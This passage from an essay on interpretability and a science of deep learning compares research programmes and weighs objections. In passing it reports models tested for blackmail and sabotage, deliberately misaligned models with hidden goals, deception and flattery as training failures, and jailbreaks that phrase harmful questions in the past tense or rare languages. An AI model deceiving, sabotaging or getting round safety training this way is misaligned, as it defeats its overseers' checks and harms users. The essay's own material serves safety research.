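| DeepMind's pragmatic approach | A safety problem in a current model | Prompts, activations or data, with simple methods first | Results on a proxy task |
| Anthropic's priorities | Misbehaviour and hidden reasoning | Internals, then how training generalises | Usefulness to safety work, mostly within 18 months |
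| Goodfire | Training data and activations | The model after retraining on changed data | Whether predictions come true and repairs work |

### Where the programmes disagree

None of these groups thinks that useful intervention requires a complete theory. Simon and colleagues point out that engineers built steam engines before anyone had worked out thermodynamics, and that the engines helped motivate the theory. Biderman and colleagues describe how the Wright brothers measured lift and drag in a wind tunnel while theory lagged. The groups disagree about how far engineers can get without such a theory. Biderman and colleagues argue that flight became a predictable branch of engineering only once aerodynamics explained the measurements.

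The DeepMind team replies with the case of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where researchers got a useful result despite understanding very little of what the model was doing. This is good evidence that partial understanding can repair a broken test, but weaker evidence that it can repair a model, because subtracting the direction during an evaluation did not improve the model's behaviour.

The groups also disagree about whether to begin with data, training dynamics or internals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends, as one proxy task, stopping emergent misalignment without changing the training data. To Biderman and colleagues, the most important question is why the data had such a broad effect, and this task would leave it out.

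Where researchers start depends largely on what they can access and when they can act. If they have the data, they can start there and prevent a behaviour before training. If the data are secret, they can still investigate a finished model by starting from its internals. In one test, AI agents equipped with natural language autoencoders could find what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model without its training data. Neither approach would have shown why class-selective neurons exist in an image classifier, because these neurons matter mainly during the first pass through the data.

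In practice, researchers move between starting points. Engels and Nanda, who helped write DeepMind's statement, later searched Gemini's fine-tuning data for the source of its unwanted behaviour.

Researchers disagree most deeply over whether anyone needs a full explanation of a network. In the introduction to an interview with Nanda, Rob Wiblin writes that Nanda sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. The DeepMind team's reasons include superposition, persistent errors in sparse autoencoders, and backup components that take over when researchers disable others. The team also points out that models now act over many steps and use tools, which makes their behaviour harder to trace than a single prediction. If Cammarata is right that neurons are mostly readable, that would remove only one of these obstacles.

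Simon and colleagues don't want a full explanation either, since their theory would describe averages. Averages work well for planning a training run, but a model's worst behaviour may be rare, and an accurate theory of average loss would not have revealed the fan-fiction pairs in Dolci. Biderman and colleagues want to explain particular behaviours, which requires more detail than a law about loss but less than a map of every circuit.

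*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that practical tests lead researchers to neglect understanding. Interpretability methods compete on these tests with simpler methods that don't look inside the model, so only research that scores well survives. The essay's example is the natural language autoencoder, whose descriptions may be invented and cannot be traced to particular parts of an activation. The DeepMind team partly answers this objection by pointing out that a proxy task can test understanding itself. In one such task, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and other researchers tried to discover it. But finding the goal wouldn't explain how training produced the computation behind it.

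### Objections to a science of deep learning

#### Engineering is enough

Developers built today's models largely by trial and error. When a model misbehaves, they can try several fixes, test each one and keep the best. Anthropic almost eliminated misbehaviour on its blackmail and sabotage tests this way, without a general theory of how training works. If this approach works for each new problem, a deeper explanation may not be worth the effort.

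Biderman and colleagues reply that such fixes often fail outside the conditions that developers tested. They cite studies in which people got around safety training by putting a harmful question in the past tense or in a language with little training data. Further fine-tuning could also weaken the safety training, even when the data was harmless. Their clearest example is DALL-E 2, an image generator that mostly drew white men when asked for a "CEO". OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which made the pictures more varied but left the bias in the model.

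These cases show that shallow fixes are fragile, but they don't show that a theory would provide better ones. A better argument for the science is that it has already changed engineering practice, since scaling laws and μP replace searches that would be too expensive at full size. The case for relying on engineering alone is strongest for behaviours that developers can measure easily, and much weaker when nobody knows what to test.

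#### Networks are too complex

A network's weights interact in billions of ways, and its training text reflects much of human culture. Perhaps no description of the network is both short enough to understand and detailed enough to predict its behaviour. Jacob Hilton estimates that researchers understand little about the best models.

Simon and colleagues agree that complexity is the main difficulty but reply that few sciences have such good access to what they study, because researchers can record every step of training and repeat it with one thing changed. Complicated systems can also follow simple laws on a large scale, as gases do, so researchers can predict how a gas behaves without tracking each molecule.

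The edge of stability shows that a simple law can hold in networks nobody understands in detail, but there may be no similar law for deception. Sharpness has a natural mathematical definition, whereas deception depends on what a model represents and on the situation. Simon and colleagues note that real data have resisted simple description, and any theory of traits like deception would probably need a theory of the data too.

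#### AI will do the research

AI systems may soon do this research faster than people can. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten measurable failures, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and used the results to improve the method. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help.

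This is strong evidence that people no longer need to do all the searching. But every failure in the experiment came with a benchmark that defined success for the agents. The researchers chose such tasks partly because an automated researcher can be dangerous where people judge its work and miss its mistakes. An explanation of why a model became deceptive is harder to score than a drop in its rate of deception.

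AI systems that do research would also need a science of deep learning, even if they wrote most of it. The field may suit them fairly well, because retraining can test many of its claims. An agent that attributes a behaviour to certain documents can retrain the model without them and compare the result with a model retrained after removing random documents instead. People would still have to check that the agent measured the right behaviour and chose a fair control.

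#### Safety cannot wait

Physicists and engineers had decades to develop aerodynamics, but if dangerous AI could arrive within a few years, research that takes twenty years to become useful would come too late. In December 2025, the DeepMind team said it considered artificial general intelligence likely enough within two to five years to give extra weight to work that would be useful in that time. The team describes basic science without clear milestones as "fumbling in the dark".

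Biderman and colleagues answer that their programme would produce useful results long before anyone has a complete theory. A reliable prediction can prevent a failed run, and a timely intervention can keep a harmful behaviour from developing. The repairs to Dolci support this answer, since they needed no general account of deep learning.

A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs by starting from their uses. Newton and Darwin, for example, could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all before developing them. This is a good reason for a field to support some research without an obvious application, but not for everyone to do such research if time is short. It also gives little help in choosing which speculative projects to fund. The DeepMind team similarly considers ambitious reverse-engineering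 one bet among several.

#### Understanding also speeds up capabilities

Knowing how training works can help developers build more powerful models before they know how to control them. Simon and colleagues list better performance for the same compute, faster training and less tuning among the practical benefits they hope for. The Chinchilla research has already shown developers how to get a better model from the same compute by training on more data. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast could reasonably see such results as harmful.

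Simon and colleagues argue that society will probably need to regulate AI and that a technology nobody can clearly describe is difficult to regulate. Developers also have strong commercial reasons to study efficiency, so if safety researchers avoided the field, they might slow it only slightly and lose knowledge they need. Neither argument shows that the benefits outweigh the harm, and the balance probably differs between projects. A better law for predicting loss helps anyone who wants a larger model. Finding preference pairs that reward harmful answers mainly changes how a model behaves, but it also lets a developer keep most of the ability gained from the same training and release the model with fewer safety problems.
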